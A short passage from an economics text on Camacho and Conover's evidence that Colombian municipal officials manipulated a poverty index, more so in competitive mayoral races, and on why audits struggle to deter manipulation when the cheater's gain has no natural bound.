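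In their web appendix, Camacho and Conover also used the number of community organisations and newspapers in each municipality as a rough measure of the risk to officials from cheating, which may be higher where citizens are better informed. These numbers didn't change over time in their data, so their effects can't easily be separated from those of other lasting differences between municipalities.

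The jump was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive. This fits the deterrence condition if a few more votes are worth more to a politician in a close race. It also shows a limit to auditing when manipulation costs are unknown. The decision-maker can use zero as a lower bound on the cost, but still needs an upper bound on the agent's gain, which has no natural limit. Medicare knows how much it pays for a diagnosis, but the Colombian government couldn't put a similar figure on an election victory. A penalty that seems large relative to a family's benefits may still be too small to deter a mayor whose career is at stake.
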